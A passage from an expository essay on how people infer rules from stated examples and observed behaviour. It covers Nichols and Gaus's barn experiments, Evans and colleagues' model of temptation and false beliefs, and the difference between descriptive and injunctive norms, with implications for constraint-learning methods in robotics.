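| Mice must not visit them | 5.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Nichols and Gaus explain this pattern by what people expect of a teacher who knows the rules and wants to be informative. On a farm where mice may go almost anywhere, such a teacher would mention the exceptions. If red and yellow are the only forbidden barns, a teacher giving two examples of forbidden barns has to name those two. If green is also forbidden, the teacher can choose from three pairs, so the chance of naming red and yellow is one in three. Those examples are therefore three times as likely if green is permitted, which favours its being permitted. If the teacher instead gives examples of permitted barns and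 leaves out green, the same calculation favours its being forbidden.

That factor seems too small for ratings as extreme as 5.7 out of 6. Participants probably found the answer easier because the story said the book has only two rules, so they knew they had seen the whole list. In ordinary life, people have to judge whether they would have heard of a rule if it existed. An employee of twenty years can assume this about the office rules, but somebody in their first week can't. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* connects this reasoning with the closed-world assumption in logic, which treats a statement as false if it can't be proved, on the grounds that any available proof would have been found.

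Of the two defaults, the one people infer from prohibitions is stronger. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, report two studies, with 114 and 49 people, in which answers differed reliably from chance among those who learned prohibitions but not among those who learned permissions. In another study, with 93 people, those who learned both kinds of rule answered more like those who learned only prohibitions. But Nichols and Gaus found that people are less inclined to assume an act is permitted if it could cause harm.

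Children aged four to six mostly agreed with the adults about permissions and prohibitions but differed about obligations. After hearing that mice have to go into the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 children said it was not okay for Marky to go into the green one, while adults leaned towards allowing it. Stegall and colleagues suggest that adults in cultures with stricter norms might answer more like the children, but they didn't test this.

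Gaus and Nichols also argue that natural liberty is the better default for a changing society, because it lets people try new things without having to justify each one. That argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm. Methods for robots also rely on one default or the other, though the papers usually don't discuss it in these terms. CoCoRL permits only mixtures of what demonstrators did, which is a form of residual prohibition, while Malik and colleagues' penalty on large constraints leans towards natural liberty.

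These experiments used written or spoken rules, so they don't show which default people would apply to behaviour they only watched. Someone who deliberately shows a newcomer the way round the lawn is acting much like a teacher who states a permission, and the newcomer might well infer that other routes are forbidden. A walker who doesn't know anybody is watching isn't teaching, so a newcomer who sees the walk may have less reason to infer this.

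### Ignorance and temptation

People can also explain a detour without assuming any rule. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from the person's route. In one example, Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one that passes a doughnut shop. Chou and colleagues' 2018 method would infer that something on the shorter route is forbidden. The 2016 model allows for other explanations, such as that Beth was avoiding temptation, or that she was heading for a noodle shop on the longer route and didn't know it was closed.

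The model represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the 30th day comes. Alice is a naive planner, meaning she doesn't foresee such changes, so she sets off for the café by the short route and ends up in the doughnut shop. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would do the same, so she takes the long route.

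Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with people's. They showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then one of the two routes, and told them the walker knew which places were open. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation or Beth avoided it.

Another 71 people saw slightly altered versions without this background and wrote their own explanations. The three most likely explanations for each route were the same in the model's results and the participants' answers, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both. Temptation is a less probable explanation because it requires Alice to like the café more than doughnuts, but not so much more that she could walk past the shop. None of the main categories of explanation was a rule against passing the doughnut shop, and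 few answers fell outside those categories, so hardly anyone can have thought of such a rule.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. Yet 54% inferred that the walker preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. An even split would still be evidence that many of them didn't simply count choices. The experiment doesn't show whether they were right, because the walkers were invented and had no true preferences. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement for testing such models.

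If the walkers all go around the lawn because they think the gate on the far side is locked, an observer would learn more by telling a few of them it is open than by recording more walks.

### What people avoid and what they disapprove of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do or avoid, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve or disapprove of. Hardly anyone wears a dinner jacket to the supermarket, but few people would object to it. Plenty of people drop cigarette ends in the street, even though many others disapprove. Prohibitions are injunctive norms, but a recording of behaviour directly shows only descriptive ones.

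In Hsu and Griffiths' first experiment, most people in the quiz group judged the missing word order to be grammatical, but they used it only 20% of the time when they described scenes with that verb themselves. This rate was not significantly different from that of the group that thought the word order was wrong. Each person described four scenes with the verb, and at a rate of 20% there is a 41% chance that none of the four descriptions would contain the missing order. Someone who only read the descriptions could easily infer a rule that the writers didn't believe in. In the experiment on contractions, where participants chose between two written forms, the quiz group did use the missing form more often.

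Young children seem quick to infer what people should do from what they see someone do. Stegall and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Schmidt and others in which three-year-olds inferred a norm from a single action, although nobody had stated one.

People may follow the same rule for different reasons. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) distinguished respect for the rule itself, outside incentives, social expectations and concern for others, and studied them in online experiments with 14,034 people. In a traffic recording, a driver who keeps a safe distance out of respect for the rule looks the same as one who fears a fine, but the two may drive differently on a road without police.

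Reactions to a violation would help separate the two kinds of norm. If one walker in a hundred crosses the lawn and nobody minds, the other 99 may simply prefer the path. If bystanders shout at the walker, or the walker apologises, that is good evidence of disapproval. A learner that receives only the walkers' positions doesn't get this evidence.
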